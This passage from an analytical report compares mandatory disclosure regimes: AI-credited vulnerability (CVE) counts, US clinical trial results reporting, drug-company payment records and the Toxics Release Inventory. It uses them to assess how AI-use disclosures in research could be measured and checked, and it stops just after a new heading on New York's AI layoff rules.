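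Estimates of the total number of AI-credited discoveries have varied widely. *The Mythos Hype Index* (Kjoelen, 2026) reported in May that fewer than 200 CVE records credited AI with helping to find the flaw. In July, VulnCheck combined two datasets and attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery, according to The Next Web. Some of that increase must be real, but the counts use different methods, so their ratio is not a growth rate.

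VulnCheck used its figure to ask whether attackers make more use of the flaws that AI finds. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%, against 1.4% of CVEs in general. This is a good use of attribution data, because it compares an outcome and not just a count. But 14 cases are few. The standard error is

√(0.013 × 0.987 / 1,061) ≈ 0.0035

The true rate could therefore plausibly be between about 0.6%, less than half the general rate, and about 2.0%, nearly one and a half times the general rate. The comparison group also includes flaws that AI found without being credited, which would hide part of any real difference. Recently published flaws may also have had less time to attract attackers.

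### Estimating AI's part from the number of CVEs

Other researchers have looked for a jump in the total number of CVEs instead of using the credits. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. Before the Mythos announcement, the highest monthly count was about 490. It reached about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July.

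If AI caused the whole rise above the old record, the excess is AI's share of July's total:

(2,500 − 490) / 2,500 ≈ 80%

AI's effect on the total depends on how many flaws people would have published without the new models. Epoch notes that growing interest in bug hunting may explain part of the spike, which would make the 80% figure too high. But AI may also have found many flaws that people would otherwise have found, so its share of discoveries could be above 80% even though its effect on the total was smaller. Credits could distinguish these cases if authorities filled them in, but Microsoft and Linux, two of the 21 organisations, published none in Syed's census.

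The counts also change after publication, as organisations add severity scores and amend records. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), the first version of Epoch's analysis, put June's total at about 1,300. A few weeks later, the total had risen by almost a fifth, to about 1,550, even though June had already ended.

In VulnCheck's *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity (2026) compared individual suppliers' CVE records so far in 2026 with the year before and found increases of 563% for Google's Chrome browser, 476% for GitHub, 170% for Apache and 157% for Mozilla. The evidence that AI caused these increases varies. Mozilla has said its team had been using frontier models to find flaws in Firefox since February. Garrity suspects AI also contributed to Chrome's increase, but found no confirmation of which tools Google used.

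At GitHub, no reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%. This rules out one unusually busy researcher as the cause and fits with many people having gained access to better tools. It also fits with any other change that affected everyone at once, such as an easier reporting process, though a nearly sixfold rise seems too large for that.

Ben Edwards, who leads modelling at the security company Empirical Security, was more cautious. In the company's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, he fitted a statistical growth model to monthly counts since 2017, allowing the growth rate to change at a point estimated from the data. Growth across the whole catalogue sped up in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. When he examined the 100 most active numbering authorities separately, he found a recent acceleration in only 24. Some of the others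 had slowed down, and VulnCheck and VulDB had been accelerating ever since they began publishing.

These results are compatible with Epoch's, since a handful of large suppliers can multiply the number of severe flaws while most authorities continue as before. Edwards's method also avoids selecting the suppliers with the most striking growth. He acknowledges its weaknesses, which include authorities that publish in irregular bursts and a model that assumes exponential growth.

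However, AI may have affected an authority even if its publication rate is steady. Edwards stresses that people must decide whether each report deserves a record. Suppose an authority can process 60 reports a month and receives 100 valid ones. It will publish 60 whether AI found ten of the 100 or 90. The forum participants described this kind of limit, with backlogs in checking, publishing and patching. The number of CVEs therefore depends on human capacity as well as discovery, and the capacity limit matters most when discoveries are growing fastest.

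### The pilot for AI laboratories

In 2026 the CVE Program decided to try letting AI companies act as numbering authorities for flaws that their models find in other people's software. These companies are best placed to disclose AI's role in finding the flaws, but the program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* does not require them to do so.

Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, check for duplicates and, where feasible, propose a fix. They must also identify the type of problem and give usable information about the affected versions. The pilot document does not require them to fill in the credits field or name the model. It recommends that they use a language model to analyse how urgent a flaw is and to suggest fixes, but does not ask them to mark the resulting text as AI-generated.

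Every CVE record lists the authority that assigned it, so a researcher could count the records that AI companies publish, but this would be a poor substitute for credits. AI companies are not allowed to assign identifiers for products whose supplier is itself a numbering authority, which rules out Microsoft, Linux, Apache and many others. Other suppliers may choose a different authority. An AI company's name on a record also doesn't necessarily mean that AI found the flaw. OpenAI (2025), for example, is already a numbering authority, but only for flaws in its own products.

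A rule would be simple to write. A pilot participant knows which model it used, so it could list the model under "tool" in every record it publishes and give the same credit line to other authorities that publish its findings. The usual objection about squabbling over credit is weak here, since the rule would cover the company's own method, not who found the flaw first. Companies might exaggerate the model's role, so the credit should also describe what human researchers did.

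The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that on 19 August the board called for a small group to review scope, duplicates and credit in AI-enabled discovery, and to recommend changes or confirm that none are needed. The minutes end with a note that Microsoft's Copilot wrote the first draft and staff reviewed it. The programme asks for less disclosure than this in its vulnerability records.

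Any new requirement would apply only to future records, because the programme's rules forbid applying changes retroactively. Researchers would also have to use the CVE catalogue directly until NIST adds a credits field to the NVD. In August 2026, NIST asked for public comments on the database's future, and Syed said he would raise the missing credits in response.

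## Clinical trial results and drug-company payments

Unlike the optional credits field in a CVE record, two disclosure requirements in American medicine are backed by fines. Since 2007, sponsors of many clinical trials have had to post the results in a public database, and since 2013, drug and device companies have had to report what they pay doctors. Both requirements are old enough that researchers have studied how many sponsors and companies comply, how some get around the rules, and what increases compliance.

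### What sponsors must post, and when

A trial's sponsor is the company, university, public body or person that starts and controls it. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires the sponsor of a covered trial to register it on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government website, and later post its results there. The Act covers most trials with a US connection that test drugs or devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It exempts phase 1 trials, which are usually the first small safety tests in people, and feasibility studies of devices.

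The sponsor must fill in standard tables of outcomes and adverse events within one year of the "primary completion date", the day the last participant is examined for the trial's main outcome. Publishing a journal article does not meet this requirement. Some sponsors can get a certificate that delays the deadline, for example when the FDA has not yet approved the product.

For ten years people disagreed about which trials the Act covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of the disagreement, and the first deadlines under it fell in January 2018.

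For measurement, registration is as useful as the results themselves. A registered trial has a dated entry, so anyone can see when the sponsor hasn't posted results. An untagged kernel commit doesn't show that a disclosure is missing, because the commit may have involved no AI. The Act also makes sponsors responsible for their own entries, so if a wrong date makes a trial look overdue, the sponsor is in breach until it corrects the date.

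### Fines that nobody pays

The FDA must warn a sponsor before fining it. It first sends a pre-notice asking the sponsor to fix the problem within 30 days. If the sponsor doesn't, the FDA can issue a public notice of noncompliance, and it can fine a sponsor that still hasn't acted after another 30 days. The fine can reach $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*. A sponsor that ignored a formal notice for a year could in theory owe about $5.5 million. The government can also withhold federal grants, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*.

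In practice the FDA rarely goes beyond its first warning, the pre-notice. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, counted 232 pre-notices since 2013. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight formal notices and no fines. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

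Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to be stricter. The agency agreed to make its pre-notices public but refused to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

The FDA's warnings may work well. In *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024) report that 57 pre-notices sent between 2013 and 2021 led to over 90% compliance. There was no comparison group, and the FDA chose whom to warn, so some of these sponsors might have reported anyway. The FDA also sent very few warnings in those nine years, given that sponsors breached the reporting duty thousands of times.

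### How many sponsors comply

The main study of the 2017 rule is *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (*The Lancet*, 2020). They downloaded the whole registry, which held 316,342 trials in September 2019. They turned the rule's definitions into code, then removed trials that the Act did not cover, whose results were not yet due, or that had a certificate of delay. This left 4,209 trials with results due.

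Of the 4,209 trials due to report results, sponsors had posted them on time for 1,722 (40.9%) and at any time for 2,686 (63.8%). The other 1,523 had no posted results. The share reported on time stopped rising in July 2018. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but they found no public record of any enforcement action under the rule. In 2018, an FDA analyst told them that the agency's goal was voluntary compliance without legal action.

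Earlier studies had found much lower compliance. Prayle and colleagues put it at 22% in 2012, and Anderson and colleagues found in 2015 that 13.4% of trials had reported within a year. But the registry did not yet hold all the fields needed to identify covered trials, so both studies included trials with no duty to report. Part of the apparent tripling in on-time reporting between the 2015 and 2020 studies therefore comes from excluding those trials.

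More recent figures have the same problem.

| Source | Date | Trials counted | Share without results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVito and colleagues | September 2019 | 4,209 trials due under the 2017 rule | 36% |
| Curtin and colleagues | January 2024 | Trials covered by the Act, about 17,000 if over 4,000 were 23% | 23% |
| FDA | March 2026 | Trials "highly likely" to be covered and past their deadline | 29.6% |

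The last figure comes from an internal analysis that the FDA (2026) published when it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The three groups used different methods, so their figures don't show that compliance improved until 2024 and then got worse. The legal duty changed too, in February 2020, when a federal court ruled that it also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. By all three figures, sponsors leave out the results of at least a fifth of covered trials, more than 18 years after the Act.

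People disagree about why trial results go unreported. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, who advise such companies, think a few may do so but most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibilities.

DeVito and colleagues' data mostly fit the lawyers' explanation. The odds of reporting were about 17 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for the smallest sponsors, which suggests that experience and administrative staff matter a great deal. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4%. However, overdue industry trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, as one would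 expect if some companies were hiding bad results.

If sponsors forget to post trial results at random, the posted results are still a fair sample of all trials. But if sponsors hide failed trials, the posted results make drugs look better than they are, and posting more trials would not necessarily fix this.

### A public list of late sponsors

The FDA does not publicly track compliance, so the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, where DeVito and colleagues work, does so on a website. The institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that ClinicalTrials.gov has data on which trials the Act covers but does not publish it, so the institute's program infers coverage from other fields. The program calculates each trial's deadline, allows 30 extra days for processing, and then lists trials still missing results as overdue under their sponsors' names. The site ranks sponsors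 and shows how much the FDA could have fined each of them.

The tracker also deals with some ways of avoiding the list. A sponsor can submit results and cancel them before the registry has checked them, so the tracker puts cancelled results in a separate category. A sponsor can't avoid the deadline by never confirming when its trial ended, because the deadline then runs from the anticipated end date. But it could still postpone that date, and the tracker would probably accept the change.

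The best evidence that such lists raise reporting comes from the United Kingdom. In January 2019 Norman Lamb, chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, wrote to 41 universities about trials on the EU's register. Bennett Institute's *Science and Technology Select Committee Chair Uses EU TrialsTracker Data* (2019) describes how he used a sister tracker to tell each university how it was doing. He gave them until the summer to post missing results and said persistent offenders would then have to explain themselves at a public hearing.

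Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022), in *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*, followed 20 of the largest UK universities. Among drug trials whose results were due, the universities' average share with results rose from 29% in October 2018 to 91% in June 2021.

The 29% figure gives a university with one due trial the same weight as a university with 61. The trials listed in the paper add up to 119 reported of 232 due in 2018 (51%) and 737 of 796 in 2021 (93%). The share rose less by this measure, but by 2021 the universities had posted results for six times as many trials. The number of due trials more than tripled in under three years, probably in part because universities were updating old entries. The tracker can detect an unreported trial only if the sponsor has marked it as completed, so it must have missed some of the backlog in 2018.

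Keestra and colleagues credit the letters. They point out that the letters referred only to drug trials, and that UK universities had posted results for only 10.2% of their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. This comparison is weak because the law required results for almost none of those trials. Their better comparison is with 26 major European research institutions, whose average reporting rate on the EU register was 28%. Campaigners were also pressing UK universities at the time, so the letters may not deserve all the credit, but such a large difference is hard to explain without political pressure.

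Private feedback has achieved much less. For *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* (2025), Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues sent report cards on 155 trials to the 92 investigators responsible at a Berlin university hospital. Many of the investigators who answered a survey liked the cards, but only one trial gained summary results in the registry over the following year. The trials had ended at least four years earlier, which may have made the investigators less willing to act. In a 2014 randomised trial that Franzen and colleagues cite, sponsors who got an email reminder posted results for 24% of trials, compared with 14% for those who did not.

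Campaigners using the tracker without Parliament's authority have also had modest results. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that average compliance among 39 sponsors it contacted rose by 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. It describes no comparison group, and a change that small could have happened without the outreach. The tracker seems to work best when the person using it can embarrass or punish a sponsor.

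### Outcomes switched after the trial

A sponsor can also meet the deadline and still mislead readers. Before a trial starts, its investigators are supposed to state which outcomes they will measure and which is the main one. Suppose they measure ten independent outcomes for a drug that does nothing. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance that at least one outcome looks significant is

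1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Investigators who report a chance result as if it had been the trial's main outcome all along make it look like a real finding. Readers cannot detect this from the article alone, but they can by comparing it with the earlier record of the trial's planned outcomes.

In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, comparing each with its protocol or registry entry. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included an average of 5.4 new outcomes each that were not identified as new. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

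Investigators sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, and COMPare objected only to changes that the article did not declare. These were common even in journals with strict editors, which suggests that a prior record does little to stop misreporting unless someone checks it.

AI disclosures usually cannot be checked against an earlier record. Authors write them when they submit a paper, and by then they know where they used AI and may have a good idea of what reviewers will dislike. A funder could create such a record by asking grant applicants how they plan to use AI. Plans change, so a mismatch between the plan and the disclosure would not prove dishonesty, but it would give an editor a specific question to ask.

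### Payments reported by the company that made them

Medical journals also ask authors to declare conflicts of interest, such as fees from a company whose drug they are testing. For a long time readers had to trust these statements. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 changed that in the United States by requiring makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies to tell the government each year what they gave doctors and teaching hospitals, including consulting fees, travel and meals. The government publishes the payments in a searchable database, Open Payments, whose data begin in August 2013. Doctors can dispute an entry, but they do not have to report anything.

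Researchers can therefore compare two accounts of the same payment. *Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians* (Okike and colleagues, 2009) did this before the database existed. It compared payments that five makers of artificial hips and knees had made public under legal settlements with what surgeons had declared at a large orthopaedic conference. The surgeons had declared 245 of 344 payments (71%), including 79% of the payments directly related to their presentations. When asked why they had left payments out, surgeons most often answered that the payment had nothing to do with their topic. Many authors who use AI only for editing reason in the same way.

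In *Evaluating Industry Payments Among Dermatology Clinical Practice Guidelines Authors*, Checketts, Sims and Vassar (2017) looked at 49 doctors who had written treatment guidelines. Forty had received payments, and the published disclosures of 22 of them (55%) did not match Open Payments.

In *A cross-sectional examination of conflict-of-interest disclosures* (2022), Baraldi and colleagues checked 118 doctors who had written 62 articles on clinical trials. The articles were published in 2017 in two of the most prestigious journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Companies had paid 106 of the doctors, and 86 of those (81%) had received payments they did not disclose. The 23 highest-paid doctors had received $6.32 million in total and did not disclose $3.00 million of it.

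These figures are in three different units. Okike and colleagues counted payments, Checketts and colleagues counted authors, and Baraldi and colleagues counted both authors and dollars. A doctor who declares a $100,000 consulting contract but forgets a $20 lunch is counted among the authors who failed to disclose, even though almost all of the money was declared. So the figures of 29% undeclared in 2009 and 81% in 2022 do not show that doctors became less honest.

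By 2017 Open Payments had been online for about three years, and any editor could have looked up an author in a few minutes. Many authors still left payments out, so a public record evidently does not make people honest by itself. These omissions matter less for measurement, because researchers can count payments directly from the companies' reports. Without needing disclosures from the reviewers, Nguyen and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that 59% of 1,962 US doctors who had reviewed papers for four leading journals had received industry payments between 2020 and 2022.

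Open Payments also has gaps. It omits doctors who practise abroad and most researchers who are not clinicians, and a payment can go unrecorded if both the company and the doctor keep quiet. In 2020 the device maker Medtronic agreed to pay about $1.1 million to settle allegations that it had failed to report payments connected with a surgeon's restaurant. By contrast, the government has yet to fine anyone for missing trial results.

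### Whose records could check an AI disclosure?

Most AI disclosure rules work like conflict-of-interest statements did before Open Payments. Authors write what they choose, and nobody can see what they left out. A journal that asks every author a direct question is closer to the trial registry, because it can see who has not answered and could publish a list of them. But a registry exposes missing results, and the more likely problem with AI is a false "no", which only another party's records could expose.

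An AI company's usage logs are the nearest equivalent to a drug company's payment records. They can show which account used which model, when and how much, and often what the user typed. A journal could ask a random sample of authors to let their AI supplier confirm whether they had used a model during the project. Some AI companies already publish statistics on how people use their products, but a journal cannot check one author's statement against totals.

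The comparison with payments fails in several ways. Both sides of a payment can record the same sum of money, but AI help has no agreed unit. Suppliers count tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, but tokens measure volume, not importance. In the earlier example of Rivera and Chen, the model might have used a million tokens to write and test the analysis code and a few hundred to propose the hypothesis. A log ranked by tokens would put the hypothesis last, although it may have shaped the paper more than anything else.

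Logs are also hard to connect to a particular paper, because a researcher may use one account for several projects, teaching and personal tasks. Conflict-of-interest rules partly avoid this problem by requiring researchers to disclose all relevant payments from a recent period, whether or not the money funded the paper. But nearly everyone would report some AI use under a similar rule.

AI use is also easier to hide than a drug-company payment. A doctor can keep a payment out of Open Payments only if the company also leaves it out. An author can run a downloadable model on their own computer, or use an undisclosed private account, without anyone else's help. If journals checked logs, the authors with the most to hide would have the most reason to switch to tools that keep none. The audit would then find high honesty among the remaining users and miss those who switched.

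AI companies may also have more reason to exaggerate than drug companies, which gain little by overstating what they pay doctors. An AI company may be glad to report that its model did most of the work on a famous result, so an auditor would need the log itself, not just the company's summary.

Privacy is the most serious obstacle. Open Payments publishes a name, an amount and a category, which some doctors dislike, but this reveals little about their work. A chat log may contain unpublished ideas, patients' details, or confidential text from a paper the user was reviewing. Giving a journal the whole log would be excessive when the question is whether a model wrote some code. The AI supplier could instead confirm whether the account generated code between two dates, for example, and keep the text private. Authors could also publish a hash of each conversation as it happens, as Anthropic does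 with unpublished security flaws, and reveal the text only to an auditor. That would prove that nobody had altered the conversations, but not that the author had registered all of them.

Employers may be the most practical source of a second record. A university that pays for its researchers' AI accounts may be able to see how they use them, and it already has duties concerning research misconduct and personal data. It could check a sample of its authors' disclosures against its usage logs and publish only the share that matched, without showing any log to a journal. The check would miss AI use on personal accounts, and an outside auditor would need to choose the sample because the university has its own reputation to protect.

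## The US inventory of toxic releases

American factories have to report how much toxic material they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds up the amounts into a national measure of pollution, the Toxics Release Inventory. The trial registry and Open Payments instead hold reports on individual trials and payments. The inventory is one of the closest precedents for treating mandatory disclosures as statistics, and researchers have been testing its figures since 1990.

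### Who reports, and what

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A chemical release in West Virginia soon afterwards put 150 people in hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law on chemical emergencies and the public's right to know. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes the inventory as a last-minute addition to that law. The EPA and most environmental groups took little interest in it, because publishing information seemed weak compared with legal limits on pollution.

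At first, only manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees had to report. They had to report on each listed chemical if they made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. These thresholds apply to the amount a plant handles, not the amount it releases.

The EPA has since expanded the list of chemicals from about 300 to more than 600. It also required seven more industries, including metal mining and electric utilities, to report from 1998, which almost tripled the reported total in a single year, according to edie's *Metal mining and electric utilities are worst industrial polluters in US*. Researchers who want a trend therefore have to use only the industries and chemicals that the rules covered throughout.

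For each chemical over the threshold, a plant reports how much it released into air, water and land, and how much waste it recycled, treated or sent elsewhere. The law doesn't require plants to measure any of this. Plants without measurements may make a reasonable estimate, often by using an "emission factor", the average amount that a given process is expected to emit. Reports are due by 1 July of the following year, and the EPA then publishes them online by plant and chemical. More than 21,000 facilities reported for 2024, according to EPA (2025).

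### The fall in reported releases

Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, counting only the chemicals and industries that had been in the inventory from the start. The EPA called the programme "tremendously successful", and policy researchers cited it as evidence that publicity could reduce pollution without legal limits.

Graham and Miller found that most of the fall in releases came in the first five years. Releases were also only about a tenth of the toxic waste that manufacturers reported. The total waste grew by 5% between 1991 and 1999, though it fell relative to output, which grew by 48%.

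Whether waste counts as a release depends partly on where a plant sends it. The inventory counts metal sent to a landfill as a release, but not metal sent to a recycler. In the mid-1990s a major recycler raised its prices, and some plants switched to landfill. Between 1995 and 1998 land disposal of metals rose by 185 million pounds, while transfers to recyclers fell by 169 million. Reported releases therefore rose even though the plants were producing little extra waste.

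Misclassification can also affect the trend. In 1997 NACWA, an association of sewage agencies, compared the inventory with its members' monitoring of industrial waste. It found that plants had reported releasing acids that they had used up neutralising other waste. The correct figure for these releases was often zero. When a plant corrects such a mistake, its reported releases fall even though its pollution has not changed.

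### Plants that stop reporting

A plant that handles 10,500 pounds of a chemical one year and 9,500 the next can stop reporting it, even if it releases nearly as much as before. The inventory then has no figure for that chemical, so anyone who adds up the plant's releases counts it as zero.

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used Massachusetts data to estimate how much this matters. The state requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, and its form has an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting a chemical. An earlier version, under the name Lori Snyder, appears in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004) and describes the method in detail.

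Between 1990 and 1999, plants reported a chemical one year and not the next in 3,758 cases. They answered the optional question in about a third of these cases, and in two-thirds of those answers they reported still using the chemical, but below the threshold. For the unanswered cases, Snyder predicted the reason from how far the plant had been above the threshold, its past releases, its industry and the year. The closer a plant had been to the threshold, the more likely it was to have dropped below it.

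Nobody knows what these plants went on releasing, so Snyder calculated the fall in releases under three assumptions.

| Assumed releases after a plant drops below the threshold | Fall in on-site releases, 1990–1999 | Fall in on-site and off-site releases, 1990–1999 | Fall in on-site and off-site releases, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 36.7% | 53.9% |
| An amount that shrinks at the average rate | 68.2% | 8.7% | 36.4% |
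| The last reported amount, every year | 43.1% | 0.6% | 30.9% |

For on-site releases, the share of the reported fall that could be an artefact of the threshold is

(75.7 − 43.1) / 75.7 ≈ 43%

The last column gives almost the same figure, and Bennear's published estimate is up to 40%. When Snyder counted only the plants that had stated they were below the threshold, the figure dropped to 15–17%.

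The 40% is probably too high. Plants had released an average of about 17,000 pounds of a chemical in the year before they stopped reporting it, and a plant that now handles less than 10,000 pounds can't keep releasing 17,000. A few very large releases may have raised that average, but the worst case, in which releases continue unchanged, is impossible for those plants. The study also can't detect plants that were always below the threshold, which pushes the estimate down.

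Tom Beierle, who discussed the paper at the EPA's workshop, also objected to treating these plants as evasive. The Massachusetts programme encouraged companies to use less of each chemical, and lower use reduces the risk of accidents in transport and storage. His point about motives is fair, but the releases are still no longer reported.

Missing reports may distort the rankings of plants more than the trend. In the worst case, 45% of plants would move to a different quarter of the ranking, and 66% of those in the cleanest quarter would no longer belong there. With only the plants that gave a reason, these figures were 25% and 33%. Errors are most common at the clean end because a plant that has stopped reporting looks like one that releases nothing.

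In 2001 the EPA reduced the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds. The number of facilities reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and the reported total rose from 374 million pounds to 443 million. Facilities that had not reported lead the year before contributed only 33.5 million pounds, or 7.6% of the new total. The old threshold had therefore excluded most facilities but little of the lead. A Minnesota enforcement programme in the 1990s found many companies that had illegally failed to report, but they were mostly small polluters and their absence had little effect on the totals.

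Missing AI disclosures don't have this advantage. A disclosure rate counts every paper equally, so a thousand missing disclosures change it by the same amount no matter how little AI each paper contains.

### Checking the reported figures

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from EPA monitors. Where plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar drops. This doesn't prove that any one plant's report was false, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report.

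Their second test looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of real measurements that range from very small to very large, the first digit is d with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This pattern, called Benford's law, means that about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who guess or round tend to produce a different pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid didn't fit the law, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not estimating these emissions accurately. The test can't show which plants were wrong, or by how much. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied the same law to later data and found signs that lead reporting improved after the 2001 rule.

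Most AI disclosures contain no numbers such as tokens used or lines generated, so an analyst could not run a digit test on them.

Some errors come from a change in method. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Boeing had begun counting all the chromium material it bought, although most of it stayed on the aircraft or in filters. When the EPA asked about the figures, the factory said they were accurate. ProPublica then contacted the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the highest cancer risk, and 29% of the 109 that replied found errors in their reports. Because these facilities had unusually high figures, they were probably more likely than others to have overstated their releases.

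Estimates can also be far too low. The EPA required 20 plants to install temporary air monitors around their boundaries and had the results by 2023. Measured pollution was higher than the estimates in nearly every case, and 156 times higher at one chemical plant in Louisiana, according to ProPublica's *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels*.

Enforcement has mostly concerned missing reports. In the inventory's first five years, the EPA carried out over 3,200 inspections and fined 683 facilities for failing to report. The FDA has done far less to enforce the reporting of trial results. But ProPublica found that the EPA almost never penalises a company for reporting the wrong amount, because it is hard to prove that an estimate is wrong when nobody measured the release. Journals would have the same trouble disproving an author's claim that AI wrote 20% of a paper.

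### What publication changed

Much of the fall in releases was still real. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, asked plants with large changes to explain them in a telephone survey. According to Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, changes in operations and production levels explained over 90% of the reductions. The plants were describing their own releases, and a plant that makes less also pollutes less. Even so, the answers suggest that changes on paper were a minor part of the early fall.

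Publication's contribution is harder to determine because air pollution law became stricter in 1990. *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, a study of circuit-board makers, attributes part of the fall to other regulation. It also finds larger reductions in states that had set reduction goals, even where there was no penalty for missing them.

Companies cared about their rankings. In interviews with 100 Wisconsin firms in the 1990s, Elizabeth David and her colleagues found that firms cut pollution mainly to comply with the law, and secondly because of their position in the inventory. David had seen little sign of communities acting on the data, but the firms expected them to. One steel company in Green Bay ranked so high that it stopped etching with acid and switched to grinding. The local sewage agency had been using the waste acid to remove phosphorus and was dismayed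 by the change.

Stronger evidence that disclosure changes behaviour comes from drinking water. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts water systems after a federal rule made larger suppliers mail water-quality reports to their customers. Suppliers covered by the rule reduced violations of drinking-water standards by 30–44%. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) studied several states and found more robust effects from the basic duty to disclose than from mailing or online posting.

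Researchers have also used the inventory to study the effects of pollution. Currie and Schmieder matched reported releases to birth records by county and found that babies were born earlier and lighter, and died more often, when reported releases were higher. The effects were larger for chemicals known to harm development than for others, as expected if the chemicals were responsible. Currie and Schmieder could do this because hospitals and registrars recorded the births independently of the polluters. To study AI's effects in the same way, researchers would need outcomes not reported by the authors who disclose AI use, such as corrections and retractions.

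### A threshold for AI disclosure

Suppose a journal requires authors to disclose AI use only if AI wrote more than half of the text. It publishes 1,000 papers a year, and AI wrote 60% of the text in 300 of them. All 300 papers include the disclosure, so the disclosure rate is 30%. The next year the journal publishes 300 similar papers, but their authors have rewritten a few paragraphs by hand to reduce AI's share to 45%. The disclosure rate falls to zero, although AI still wrote nearly half of each of those papers.

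No paper is above the threshold, so nobody has broken the rule, the reporting rate hasn't fallen, and an audit for undisclosed AI use would find nothing wrong. The reporting rate is accurate, but it no longer describes how authors work.

Authors near the disclosure threshold might not need to rewrite anything to stay below it. A plant can check its purchase records to see how much of a chemical it used, but there is no agreed way to calculate AI's share of a paragraph that a person drafted, a model rewrote and the person then corrected. An author can therefore sincerely choose an estimate that falls below the threshold.

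A question that every author must answer is less vulnerable to this. If the form asked whether AI wrote none of the text, up to a quarter, up to half, or more, the 300 papers would move down one band but stay in the record. An author could truthfully answer "none" only by giving up AI altogether. Authors can still lie, and if editors are suspicious of the higher bands, authors will again keep their AI use just below each boundary. But an analyst could see the papers clustering there, whereas a threshold leaves only blanks, like those left by employers who decide that New York's rules on AI layoffs and hiring tools don't cover them.

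Snyder suggested adding the Massachusetts question to the federal form, so that plants would say why they had stopped reporting. An EPA official at the workshop replied, "That's not going to happen." The agency was then trying to reduce paperwork. It had estimated that the lower lead threshold would cost $80 million in the first year, or about $12,400 for each additional facility.

A question about AI would take much less time to answer than a report on toxic releases, because authors wouldn't have to measure anything. Five minutes on a short list of tasks for each of the 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 would have added up to about 1,600 hours. *Toxics Release Inventory* (Logomasini, 2010), which is critical of the inventory, cites an EPA estimate that wider use of a shorter form would save industry 165,000 hours. Careless answers may be a bigger problem than the time spent, since authors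 who used no AI would have to fill in the form too.

The EPA's short form suggests a way to limit the burden. A plant with small amounts of waste can certify that it is under the limit for the full report, without giving quantities. A journal could likewise ask everyone for a quick answer on each task, and ask for details only from those who used AI for analysis or other substantial work. But when the limit is higher, plants report fewer quantities. After the EPA raised the limit in December 2006, plants filed 12,365 short forms for that year, 13% more than for the year before, according to the Center for Effective Government's *EPA Releases 2006 TRI Data*.

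## New York's rules on AI layoffs and hiring tools

New York State asks employers whether AI or automation contributed to their layoffs. That is harder to answer than how many pounds of a chemical a factory released, which the Toxics Release Inventory requires factories to estimate. New York City separately requires employers to publish bias audits of the software that helps them choose staff. Both rules have produced very few disclosures, for different reasons.

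### A box that nobody ticked

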